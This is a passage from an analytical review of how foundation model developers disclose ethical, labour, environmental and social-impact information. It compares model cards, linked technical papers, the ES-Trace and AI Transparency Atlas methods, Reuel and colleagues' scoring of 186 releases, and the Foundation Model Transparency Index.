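The incidents and the model cards largely concern different systems. The AI Incident Database includes robots and commercial search engines, while 62% of the models in Rao and colleagues' data were language models. Li and colleagues included only generative AI, which is closer to what foundation models do, and found malicious use in 198 of 499 incidents (40%). Malicious use was the most common cause of incidents for systems that produce images, audio or video. For systems that produce text, false statements presented as fact were a prominent cause.

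The shortage of misuse warnings therefore partly reflects the kinds of models on the site. The developer of a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has little reason to write about fraud, while the developer of an image generator has much more. Li and colleagues' data included many cases of sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent. Every known tool used to make them was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion.

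Much of the recorded misuse of general models is predictable, though developers can't foresee every use. Li and colleagues coded only 6 of the 499 incidents as cases in which a developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use. That count is uncertain, because the coders worked from public reports and would seldom have known what a developer had anticipated. But the common cases were impersonation, political deepfakes, scams and sexual images, all of which a developer releasing a realistic image or video generator today could easily list.

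A warning would not deter a criminal, and most of the people harmed in these incidents had not used the AI system, so they had no reason to read its card. A warning would probably help an honest company that adapts the model, which could respond by labeling generated videos or blocking requests for images of real people.

### Copies and percentages

Rao and colleagues used all 37,401 risk mentions from the cards for the comparison, including copies. They reasoned that the same risk can also appear in several research papers and the same harm in several news reports. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because researchers who repeat a risk in a new framework have at least chosen to include it, while a developer may copy a model card without reading it. The AI Incident Database also combines news reports about one event, so an event counts only once however many reports cover it.

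A few authors can therefore have a large effect on the developers' figures. If the card for a popular foundation model listed six kinds of bias and 500 people copied it when uploading adapted versions, their cards would contribute 3,000 mentions, or 8% of the total, even though one team wrote the text. Rao and colleagues report the same 44% for discrimination and 37% for system failures for the catalog of distinct risks. They don't explain whether the two sets of data gave identical results, so it is unclear how much the copying matters.

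The percentages also measure how developers divide their attention, not how many developers mention a subject. A card with nine technical limitations and one clear warning about fraud would devote 10% of its mentions to misuse. Deleting the nine limitations would raise that to 100%, even though the card would be worse. The 4% for misuse could mean that many developers gave it one sentence each or that a few discussed it at length. The share of cards with any misuse warning would measure coverage better, though it would still leave out warnings that developers published elsewhere.

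The researchers' percentages have a similar weakness. Slattery and colleagues recorded the risks in each framework but not how likely or severe they were. A framework that divides economic harm into five types adds five entries, even if its authors consider a single entry on weapons more urgent. The 18% for socioeconomic and environmental harm therefore shows that researchers often list such risks, but not that they worry about them most.

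## What is missed when only the model card is read

Most counts of ethics disclosures cover only model cards, so they leave out anything a developer published in a separate paper, code repository or dataset card. When Xu and colleagues followed the links on the cards of 26 models that can write code, the average disclosure score rose by more than half. Even then, they found little about workers' pay, working conditions or carbon emissions.

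OLMo 2, a family of openly released language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), shows how a card-based count can go wrong. The researchers checked the inventory that OWASP's generator produced for the version with 7 billion parameters. The generator had found the link to the model's technical paper but listed energy consumption as missing. Yet the paper, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives 131 megawatt-hours (MWh) for pretraining, the longest stage of training. Ai2 multiplied this by 1.2 for the data centre's overheads and by the carbon intensity of the local grid:

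131 MWh × 1.2 × 0.332 tonnes per MWh ≈ 52 tonnes of CO2 equivalent

The information was missing from the model card but not from Ai2's documentation as a whole. Erfan and colleagues found that environmental fields were mostly empty in inventories from the same generator, and some of that information may also have been documented outside the model cards.

### How ES-Trace follows the links

Xu and colleagues published their method, ES-Trace, in October 2026. They applied it to models from 10 publishers, including Meta's Code Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Ai2's OLMo. Fifteen of the models specialise in code, and the other 11 are general-purpose. All are official releases, so they are much closer to foundation models proper than the typical Hugging Face upload, and probably better documented.

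ES-Trace starts by building a graph, a map of publishers, models and documents and the connections between them. It connects each publisher to its models, and each model to related ones, such as the next release or another size. It also connects each model to the documents that its card links to. For each link, the graph records whether it appears in the card's metadata or its text, and whether the model's publisher or someone else wrote the document. The researchers could then score each model at four documentation scopes:

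1. The model card alone.
2. The card and the publisher's own documents linked in its metadata, often including a technical paper.
3. The same documents plus the publisher's own documents linked in the card's text.
4. All of these plus linked documents by others, such as another company's dataset card.

They followed links only one step and included at most one technical paper and one code repository per model. This gave them 77 documents, which they downloaded on 27 August 2026.

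A language model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored each document on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, which means obtaining the data, labour and other resources behind a model responsibly. The aspects come from an earlier study involving two of the same researchers, *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 803 papers and surveyed 32 practitioners. The practitioners cared most about intellectual property, the environment and the rights of people whose data goes into a model, and tended to overlook labour rights and social responsibility.

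For every document and aspect, Gemma answered five yes/no questions:

1. Does the document mention the aspect at all?
2. Does it go beyond asserting that the aspect exists or that someone considered it?
3. Does it specify an object, process or party?
4. Could an outsider identify that object, process or party?
5. Does it include something verifiable, such as a link, a figure or a named document?

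The score is the number of yes answers before the first no. A bare statement that the developer considered fair pay would score 1. The paper for StarCoder, a code model from the BigCode project, scores 5 for fair wages because it gives an hourly rate of $7.30. No other publisher's own document reached 5 on wages.

A statement can be checkable without being informative. Nvidia's card for the HelpSteer dataset also scores 5 for wages. It names the standards that the contractor Scale AI uses to set pay, but gives no amount.

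Gemma had to quote a passage for each "yes" answer. A program confirmed that all 2,589 passages appeared in the text Gemma had received, and looked for four kinds of unsuitable evidence, such as a passage from a citation entry. These checks changed only 6 of 1,447 scores. They could detect invented quotations, but not most cases in which Gemma had misjudged a real one.

Two of the researchers therefore scored a sample of 230 document-aspect pairs without seeing Gemma's answers. They both scored the same 80 pairs and divided the other 150 between them.

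| Comparison | Pairs | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher with the other | 80 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Gemma with the researchers | The same 80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Gemma with the researchers, adjusted for sampling | 230 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Weighted kappa penalises large differences in score more than small ones. Gemma's scores matched the researchers' scores slightly less closely than the researchers' scores matched each other. The gap in kappa was 0.08 and not statistically significant, but the confidence interval extends to 0.19, so Gemma could be noticeably worse than a second human coder. The comparison also doesn't test whether the five questions are good ones, because Gemma and the researchers used the same questions.

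Gemma processed only part of each technical paper, mainly tables and paragraphs that matched keywords for the aspect being scored. It could have missed disclosures with unexpected wording, so the scores for papers are lower bounds.

### What the linked documents add

With the model cards alone, the mean score was 1.77 out of 5, and 55% of the combinations of model and aspect had no evidence. Adding the publishers' documents linked in the metadata raised the mean to 2.58. Adding those linked in the text raised it to 2.71, and adding documents by others raised it to 2.82. With all these sources included, 34% of the combinations still had no evidence. Most of the gain came from the metadata links, which a program can follow automatically.

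Adding documents beyond the model card was almost certain to raise scores somewhat, because a model's score for an aspect is the highest that any of its documents received. An extra document cannot lower that score, and Gemma may mistakenly score it too high. The differences between aspects are therefore more informative than the overall rise.

| Aspect | Mean, card only | Mean, all linked documents | Models with no evidence in any |
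|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency about data and processes | 4.79 | 4.96 | 0% |
| Accuracy of generated code | 3.65 | 4.88 | 0% |
| Acknowledgement of sources | 4.27 | 4.73 | 0% |
| Accessibility of resources | 4.15 | 4.65 | 0% |
| Diversity of perspectives | 2.73 | 4.50 | 4% |
| Representation of different groups | 3.38 | 4.31 | 4% |
| Energy consumption | 2.58 | 3.96 | 12% |
| Licensing | 3.54 | 3.69 | 0% |
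| Benefits to affected communities | 1.88 | 3.69 | 8% |
| Fairness | 1.15 | 3.15 | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 0.77 | 2.58 | 31% |
| Data quality and contamination | 0.50 | 2.46 | 42% |
| Philosophy and religion | 0.00 | 1.62 | 62% |
| Distinctness of output from its sources | 0.81 | 1.46 | 62% |
| Emissions and pollution | 0.19 | 1.35 | 73% |
| Informed consent | 0.50 | 1.08 | 77% |
| Fair wages | 0.00 | 1.04 | 73% |
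| Legal employment | 0.23 | 0.96 | 58% |
| Culture | 0.31 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Working conditions | 0.15 | 0.54 | 85% |

Fairness, data contamination and privacy gained about two points each. Technical papers had a higher mean score than model cards or dataset cards. Papers were also the most useful source in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026). A language model wrote cards for 48 popular models from their papers and repository files, and the papers affected the quality of the cards more than any other source.

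The linked documents added much less about labour. Only 4 of the 26 models had any evidence on working conditions. The two highest scores went to IBM's Granite models, whose cards link to Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset. Nvidia's statement about the people who worked on that dataset is relevant to Granite because IBM used the data, but it does not cover how IBM treats workers it hires itself.

Such documents can also change how developers rank. Granite rose from sixth of the ten model families to first once the researchers included documents by others. Google's CodeGemma fell from second to fifth, although the program that searched for links missed its technical report.

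### Changes between releases

Developers can seem to be disclosing more over time or less, depending on which documents are read. The researchers compared 16 pairs of successive releases and counted changes of at least three points on any aspect.

| Documents read | Large declines | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards only | 14 | 7 |
| All linked documents | 7 | 16 |

Someone who read only the model cards would have missed 13 improvements, all of which came from technical papers. Two were errors, because the paper was about a different model, but removing them still leaves twice as many improvements as declines.

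Changes in score correlated more closely with how much a developer had rewritten the card than with how many releases separated the models. A developer who shortens a card can therefore appear less open than before, even if the accompanying paper contains more than the last one.

Someone who reads only the model cards can also miss a decline in emissions reporting. None of the four OLMo cards mentions emissions, so the cards show no change from one release to the next. The linked papers give about 70 tonnes for the first OLMo and 154 tonnes for two sizes of OLMo 2, but the Olmo 3 report gives no figure.

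Olmo 3 scored 0 for emissions because Xu and colleagues followed only the links in the model cards, with one technical paper per model. Ai2 researchers had published its emissions elsewhere, three months before Xu and colleagues collected their documents. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimated 647 tonnes for the final training runs and about 4,251 tonnes in total, which includes experiments, generating training data and manufacturing the hardware.

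Morrison and colleagues also show that a model can score 5 for emissions while reporting only part of them. Experiments and failed runs accounted for 82% of the computing time used to develop and train Olmo 3. OLMo 2 scored 5 with estimates that covered only pretraining, and Ai2 described those estimates as lower bounds.

### Evidence credited to the wrong model

Even a working link can lead to information about another model. StarCoder2 comes in three sizes, and its paper gives emissions for the two smaller ones and promises an estimate for the largest. The largest model scored 5 because its card links to that paper, although the researchers found no estimate for it in either document.

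Other links were wrong or out of date. The cards for two older Qwen models link to code repositories that now have new names and describe Qwen3. The metadata for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 points to a paper about an earlier model, DeepSeekMoE.

A document can also cover several releases. BigCode's About page describes both StarCoder and StarCoder2. StarCoder's training data contains only code with permissive licences, while StarCoder2's also includes code with no licence. Gemma used the description of StarCoder2's data as evidence about licensing for StarCoder. Someone relying on that evidence could misjudge the legal risk.

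Two documents about the same model can give different figures. Code Llama's card gives 65.3 tonnes of emissions for training nine models, while its paper, which Meta updated after a later release, gives 228.55 tonnes for twelve. Both figures are totals for the group rather than for the single model that a user downloads.

These errors had little effect on the averages. Removing the StarCoder2 evidence lowered the mean for publishers' own documents from 2.71 to 2.70, and excluding the misdirected Qwen and DeepSeek links lowered it to 2.69. The errors matter more to someone choosing a model. Of the 158 scores that rose when the researchers added publishers' own documents, 64 depended entirely on eight documents that several models shared. A mistake in one of these documents could therefore affect the scores of several models.

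### Searching the web instead

*AI Transparency Atlas*, from December 2025, describes a program that searches the web rather than following links from a model's Hugging Face card, so it can assess closed models such as GPT-5, which have no such card. For each item on a list, the program sends queries to Perplexity, a search service. Three language models then judge whether the results cover the item in detail, merely mention it or omit it, and the majority decides. Evaluating 50 models cost less than $3.

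The items have different weights, which add up to 100 points:

| Section | Points |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 |
| Critical risk, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | 20 |
| Model details | 15 |
| Model data | 15 |
| Intended use | 10 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 |

Tests of bias and fairness are worth 3 points, privacy risks 2 and energy use 1. There is no item for labour, although the Stanford University index the Atlas used as a reference point had a group of labour indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a later edition, covers how companies pay data workers, where those workers are and what protections they have.

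xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. But a high score is compatible with no disclosure on some ethical issues. The section scores on the AI Transparency Atlas website give xAI's Grok 4 a total of 93.5 points. It received only 2 of the 5 points for implementation and sustainability. Energy is the only item there worth a single point, and the website awards each item all or nothing, so Grok 4 can't have received that point.

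The weights also affect which gaps look largest. Models lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these items is worth 4 points, so the 50 models could lose up to 200 on each. Energy is worth 1 point, so they could lose at most 50 on it, even if no developer had published a figure. The point losses therefore can't show that developers document energy better than deception.

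The scoring rule is uncertain because superficial statements score lower than detailed ones according to the paper, but the website describes an all-or-nothing rule. The paper's text gives the number of items as 23, but its table lists 36. The paper also doesn't compare the labels with human coding, so there is less reason to trust its scores than those from ES-Trace.

The paper also examined a separate sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, without the web search. About 65% contained something on safety evaluation and 60% on bias and fairness, but often without detail. The bias figure is far above the 24% that Mehraj and colleagues found in 90 popular cards. It is hard to tell why the figures differ, because the paper describes its sample only as diverse and doesn't explain how the cards were chosen. The paper also found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use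 a model.

A web search can find documents that no card links to, such as the paper on Olmo 3's emissions. But when it finds nothing, the developer may have published nothing, or the search may have failed. Repeating the search a month later could give different results. When researchers follow only declared links, they know exactly which documents they have checked. A sensible approach would be to follow the links first, then search for the aspects that still score 0, confirming which model each document describes.

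### Which gaps remain

The best-supported finding is that information about labour is scarce. For each of the three labour aspects, ES-Trace found nothing for 58% to 85% of models, even with every linked document included. Reuel and colleagues found information about labour in few foundation model releases, although they also searched blog posts and press releases. A company could have published a relevant policy somewhere neither team looked, but few people choosing a model would find it there.

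Developers disclose more about environmental impact than their model cards suggest. The emissions field was absent from all 26 cards in ES-Trace, but some of the linked papers contained estimates. Counts based on cards or metadata therefore understate disclosure for models with papers. Still, most of the models had no evidence on emissions in any linked document.

Earlier findings about bias and privacy are the most likely to change. Puhlfürß et al. and Mehraj et al. found few accounts of how developers detect or reduce bias, but they read only cards. The large increase in ES-Trace's fairness scores suggests that some developers put such details in their papers. The earlier results still describe what people learn from the card alone, but they are weak evidence that the developers did no testing.

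ES-Trace can't test Rao and colleagues' finding that developers rarely warn about misuse, because none of its 20 aspects covers misuse. The shortage of such warnings on Hugging Face cards probably doesn't extend to the largest developers, though the evidence for this, from the Atlas, is indirect. Of the eight models shown first on the Atlas website, all from large companies, seven received more than half the points for critical risk.

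For most of the small models on Hugging Face, following links may add little. Someone who uploads a compressed copy of another model is unlikely to write a paper about it, so the links would lead mainly to the original developer's documents. Xu and colleagues excluded such copies, so their results can't show how much those documents would add.

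## How 186 foundation model releases report on social impact

When developers release a foundation model, they usually publish nothing about most of its social effects. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 releases from 54 developers on seven kinds of impact, and two thirds of the 1,302 scores were 0. Only 15 releases reported anything about the people who label data or moderate content. Outside evaluators described their tests of the same kinds of models in much more detail, but the way Reuel and colleagues found those tests exaggerates the difference.

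### The releases and the later sources

The researchers collected their material between July and October 2025. They included versions of a model that its own developer had fine-tuned, such as the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, but left out versions made by other people. OpenAI has the most releases in the sample, with 17, followed by Google with 15, Mistral with 11 and Alibaba with 10.

They also gathered 248 sources published after the models came out, including research papers, websites and leaderboards. To find papers, they used an academic search tool with phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" followed by a keyword like "bias", "carbon" or "labor", and kept only those from 2024 onwards. For leaderboards, they searched Google and Hugging Face with similar keywords.

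Reuel and colleagues call all 248 sources third-party in the abstract of the version of their paper published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. But by their own count, only 211 came entirely from third parties. The other 37 included developers' later reports about their own models.

Two coders independently scored 390 items, 140 from the release documents and 250 from the later sources. They gave the same score to 333 items (85%) and came within one point on 375 (96%). Only two items had the largest possible gap, a 0 from one coder and a 3 from the other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the release documents and 0.83 for the later sources.

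Some of that agreement was easy to reach, because coders can easily tell when a launch report never mentions energy. The researchers also checked whether disagreements arose because some coders were stricter than others. In five of the seven dimensions, scores varied more by item than by coder, which suggests that most disagreements were about difficult passages.

### The seven dimensions

The dimensions come from Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They developed their framework in workshops with about 60 experts and researchers, followed by a year of literature reviews. It separates what someone can evaluate in a "base system", which has no particular application yet, from what someone can evaluate only by studying people and society. The base system has seven dimensions:

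- Bias, stereotypes and representational harm: the model portrays a group negatively or links it to a stereotype.
- Sensitive content and cultural values: the model produces material such as hate speech, threats or sexual images of people who did not consent. What counts as sensitive varies between cultures.
- Disparate performance: the model gives worse results for some people, such as speakers of less common languages.
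- Environmental costs: training and running the model use energy and cause carbon emissions.
- Privacy and data protection: the model memorises personal information or reveals it. Reuel and colleagues also put the reproduction of copyrighted text here.
- Financial costs: the hardware, computing and working hours behind the model, which affect who can afford to build or study one.
- Data and content moderation labour: the working conditions of people who label data, filter it or review harmful material.

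Solaiman and colleagues list five further categories of impact on society: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Reuel and colleagues left these out because such impacts depend on how people use a model, which its developer often doesn't know. Their labour scores therefore cover the workers who help produce a model, not those whose jobs it might replace.

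None of the seven dimensions covers fraud, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, so publishing tests on these subjects doesn't raise a developer's score. The researchers read reports on tests that developers ran with outside bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR, but did not score them because most concerned such risks. The study therefore can't show whether foundation model developers warn about misuse more often than the Hugging Face uploaders in Rao and colleagues' catalog did.

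### What earns a 0, 1, 2 or 3

These invented examples apply the scoring rules to two of the dimensions.

| Score | Disparate performance | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about differences between groups | Nothing about energy, emissions or computing |
| 1 | "Quality may vary by language" | The type of chip and the number of hours it ran |
| 2 | Accuracy in ten languages on a named benchmark | Total emissions from training, with no explanation |
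| 3 | The same results, with the test method and its limits | Total emissions, with the calculation and what it covers |

Ai2's emissions estimate for OLMo 2 is the kind of reporting that earns a 3 for environmental costs.

Hardware details count towards both environmental and financial costs, so a developer that names its chips and gives the training time can get a point in each dimension without mentioning pollution or money.

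Reuel and colleagues did not judge the quality of the tests, so a poor test could score 3 if the developer described it thoroughly. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of evaluating a multilingual system only in English. They also warn that tests for stereotypes can flag neutral facts, such as a high rate of lactose intolerance in a population.

They also note that developers often rely on tests built within the same company, as Meta did for OPT-175B, an early open language model. Reuel and colleagues praise Meta's reporting on bias for models including OPT, but a company can explain its own test clearly without making it independent.

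### Results by dimension

The table combines Reuel and colleagues' published quarterly averages with their counts of zero scores. The last column gives the number of scores for outside evaluations of the same dimension.

| Dimension | Releases with any report | Average, all 186 releases | Average, releases with a report | Third-party scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 93 (50%) | 0.91 | 1.8 | 1,388 |
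| Financial costs | 86 (46%) | 0.54 | 1.2 | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 77 (41%) | 0.66 | 1.6 | 154 |
| Disparate performance | 65 (35%) | 0.72 | 2.0 | 386 |
| Bias | 61 (33%) | 0.70 | 2.1 | 465 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 0.28 | 1.6 | 162 |
| Labour | 15 (8%) | 0.12 | 1.5 | 0 |

Sensitive content has the highest coverage and average score, and outsiders also study it most. Financial costs come second in coverage, perhaps surprisingly for a commercially delicate subject. The 86 releases that covered them earned only 100 points in total, so at least 72 must have scored exactly 1. Most of these developers probably gave some hardware details but no monetary figure.

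Two thirds of releases scored 0 on bias, but developers who did report on it usually gave actual results. Puhlfürß et al. and Mehraj et al. found few such results, probably in part because they read only model cards.

Google made a disproportionate share of the privacy disclosures. Its 15 releases earned 19 of the 52 points awarded for privacy, and OpenAI's 17 releases earned 8.

The labour scores are even more concentrated. All 23 points went to six developers: Google with 10, Cohere and OpenAI with 4 each, Ai2 and Alibaba with 2 each, and the research collaboration BigScience with 1. The other 48 developers scored 0 on every release. The low total is consistent with the results from ES-Trace. The coders' agreement on labour is largely untested, but the result would change only if they had missed a great many disclosures.

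### Results by developer

Google has the highest average score of the ten developers below, but it is less than half the maximum of 3.

| Developer | Releases | Overall | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Cohere | 6 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
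| OpenAI | 17 | 0.74 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Ai2 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.51 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 10 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Meta earned a third of its points on environmental impact. Anthropic earned 29 of its 32 points on bias, sensitive content and disparate performance. Anthropic's overall score is low partly because its releases contained almost nothing on the other four dimensions, and partly because its tests for dangerous capabilities don't count toward the score.

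Eleven developers, including xAI, scored 0 on all seven dimensions. However, xAI's Grok 4 scored 93.5 out of 100 in the AI Transparency Atlas, which covers more sources and mostly different subjects. A company could score well there while publishing little about the seven dimensions at launch, but a gap this large is worth checking by hand.

Averages for a developer also hide changes over time. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely in the latest release in the sample. Its average score of 1.50 for bias describes neither period well. Someone choosing a model would learn more from the documentation for that model than from the developer's average.

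Several of the researchers have ties to developers in the sample. The study is a project of EvalEval, a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. One of the three lead authors and two senior authors work at Hugging Face. A third senior author works at EleutherAI, and a fourth has funding from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

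The results show no obvious favouritism towards the hosts. Hugging Face's releases averaged 0.43 and EleutherAI's averaged 0.61, compared with 0.56 for the whole sample. The researchers have published their scores and code, so others can check individual judgements.

Simple averages can mislead when developers differ in several ways at once. Reuel and colleagues therefore fitted a regression, which estimates how each feature of a model or report affects its score while holding the others constant. The features are the type of organisation, whether anyone can download the model, whether the report comes from the developer, and the year. The regression treats the four scores as bands on a continuous scale of detail.

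The model also groups developers by country and countries by region. The estimate for a developer with only one release is pulled towards the average for its country, so a single excellent or terrible report has less influence on it.

In this analysis, reports on models from universities and non-profits had about four times the odds of a higher environmental score than those on company models. Reports on models that anyone can download had about twice the odds of a higher score for financial costs. For bias and sensitive content, the differences between types of organisation were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

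### Changes over time

The average score in 2025 was half what it was in 2022. Each annual figure in the table is an average of the quarterly figures, weighted by the number of releases in each quarter.

| Period | Releases | All seven dimensions | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 10 | 0.74 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
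| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 2025, first quarter | 14 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 2025, second quarter | 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 2025, third quarter | 11 | 0.66 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Environmental reporting fell the most. Its average dropped from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.50 a year later, stayed between 0.40 and 0.79 until the end of 2024, and then fell to roughly 0.2 in 2025. Reuel and colleagues date the decline to after the third quarter of 2023, but the steepest drop came before then.

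The 2.25 average came from four releases, so one detailed report made a large difference. The mix of developers also changes from quarter to quarter. Meta nearly always scored well on environmental reporting, so the average would fall if other companies released more models, even if Meta reported as before.

Changes in a single developer's reporting can't be due to new companies entering the sample. Meta's reporting on bias was weaker in its latest release, and the researchers describe similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's decline can't include reporting on the environment, because all nine of its releases scored 0 for it.

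The decline may be slightly exaggerated because the researchers used the latest version of each document. The developer of a 2022 model had about three years to add details, while the developer of a model from September 2025 had weeks at most. It is unclear how often developers made such additions.

The overall average reached a low of 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, when all 22 releases scored zero for privacy and labour. It rose to 0.66 in the next quarter, mainly because scores for bias, sensitive content and privacy increased, but scores for the environment did not recover.

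The third quarter had only 11 releases, so a few companies with well-documented launches could have produced the whole improvement without a change across the industry. If three releases had each earned 12 of 21 possible points, the other eight would have averaged 0.27, almost the same as the quarter before.

The two quarters show that the decline wasn't steady. The annual figures are better evidence of a long-term fall, although the fall since 2023 is much smaller than the one before it.

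### Testing the gap between developers and outsiders

Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party reports averaged 2.64. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report sparsely, while third parties provide broader and more rigorous coverage. The gap of almost two points also seems to support *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025), which argues on broader grounds for stronger third-party evaluation and better ways to report flaws.

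However, the researchers sampled developers and outside evaluators differently. They scored every release on all seven dimensions, recording a 0 wherever the developer had published nothing, but they found outside sources by searching for evaluations. A university team that tested a model's accuracy but ignored bias would therefore probably be missing from the sample rather than scored 0 for bias.

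The number of third-party scores ranges from 1,388 for sensitive content to none for labour, so the coders did not score every outside source on all seven dimensions.

The regression adjusts for country, developer, type of organisation, openness and year, but it can't adjust for zeros that never entered the data. The researchers report that the gap persists after these adjustments, as one would expect if missing zeros caused much of it.

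Removing the zeros from the release reports gives a more even comparison of how thoroughly developers describe the evaluations they report.

| Group of reports | Average score |
|---|---|
| Release reports, including zeros | 0.56 |
| All developers' reports, as published | 0.77 |
| Release reports, without zeros | 1.70 |
| Developers' later reports | About 2 |
| Third-party reports | 2.64 |

The 0.77 is higher than the 0.56 because it appears to include developers' later reports. Without the zeros, the gap between release reports and third-party reports shrinks by more than half, from 2.08 points to 0.94.

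Developers' later reports are even more comparable to third-party work, because they mostly entered the sample through similar searches. They average about 2, which leaves a gap of roughly 0.6 points between them and third-party work. That average comes from subtracting the release scores from the published totals, and it rests on only about 200 scores. Reuel and colleagues observe that these later reports tend to be more comprehensive than the release reports, but the missing zeros would help produce that result too.

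Some of the remaining gap probably reflects the documents' different purposes. Researchers writing about bias can use a whole paper to explain their test, while a developer launching a model also has to cover its speed, price, accuracy and much else, and may give bias only a paragraph. A paragraph that short is less useful to readers, but it isn't strong evidence that the developer tested carelessly.

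The gap also varies greatly between dimensions. It is smallest for financial costs, where developers' odds of a higher score were about 9 times lower (a log-odds difference of −2.22 in the regression), and largest for disparate performance, where their odds were over 100 times lower (−4.66).

The gap in scores for financial costs seems to come entirely from developers who reported nothing and so scored zero. Those who reported something averaged 1.2, while later reports, nearly all from third parties, averaged about 1.0. The two groups' scores also partly measure different things. The researchers excluded the prices that developers charge customers, since these reflect business strategy, but counted outsiders' estimates of what it costs to complete a task.

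The data contain no third-party scores for labour, so there is nothing to compare developers' labour scores with. The paper's text describes a gap in all seven dimensions, but the main regression puts the labour difference at −0.03, with an uncertainty interval from −3.1 to 2.4. A later check that allowed for differences between coders gave a 98% probability that developers scored lower on labour too, though it is hard to see what could support this without third-party scores.

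The number of third-party scores also overstates how much independent evidence there is. The 2,719 scores came from fewer than 248 sources, an average of more than ten per source. A leaderboard that applies one test to fifty models can contribute fifty scores with much the same level of detail. The regression has no term for the source, so it treats these scores as more independent than they are, and the published intervals are probably too narrow.

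The comparison of 0.77 with 2.64 is therefore a poor estimate of the difference in quality between developers' and outsiders' reporting, though this doesn't show that the two report equally well. The finding that developers leave many dimensions blank is unaffected, because it depends only on the release reports. To compare coverage fairly, researchers could take a fixed list of models and check, for each dimension, whether the developer or any outsider had published an evaluation.

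### What outsiders can and cannot find out

Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes and toxic output, compare its results across languages, and check for some privacy risks, such as whether it can be made to repeat personal information from its training data. Reuel and colleagues found hundreds of scores from outside evaluators on these subjects, mostly for American models, followed by Chinese ones. People who rely on less popular models have fewer independent results to consult.

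But outsiders depend on the developer for other facts:

- where the training data came from;
- how many people labelled data or moderated content, in which countries, on what tasks and under what conditions;
- what the developer spent;
- how much computing the training took, and on what equipment.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate environmental costs by running an open model on their own machines, but this doesn't show what resources the developer used for training. In the study's data, none of Anthropic's releases has an environmental score above zero, and there are no third-party environmental evaluations of its models. Even developers willing to report may lack some of the information, because some computing providers won't disclose where their data centres are, according to one person the researchers interviewed.

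It would be sensible to assign each evaluation to whoever has the necessary access and independence. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes nine criteria for choosing who should develop an evaluation. It also recommends accrediting evaluators and helping outside evaluators connect with AI companies. This could improve tests of bias, but even a skilled, accredited evaluator could not infer an annotator's wages from a model's answers.

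Developers also publish some information months after release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published its own fairness results a year and a half later. Environmental information for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large also appeared about six to eighteen months after release. By then, many organisations had presumably chosen a model, and some may have moved on to its successor.

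## How transparency scores rank the companies

Foundation model companies differ widely in how much they disclose. In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but the average for the nine companies in both editions fell less than half as much.

### How the index works

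Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere produce the index. They ask 100 yes/no questions, called indicators, about each company's flagship model and its company practices, and give one point for each yes. In 2025, 34 indicators covered the resources that go into a model, 30 covered the model itself, and 36 covered its use after release. Reuel and colleagues, by contrast, graded individual releases for depth.

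For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers asked 23 companies to each write a report addressing every indicator, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports from public material for six others, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 89.4%, and settled the rest by discussion.

Companies could then respond. On average, they clarified or corrected their disclosures on 19 indicators and gained almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. In 2023, when only public material counted, the eight companies that contested their scores gained an average of 1.25 points. Companies that take part can now disclose information for the first time in their reports to the index, where someone who reads only the model card won't see it.

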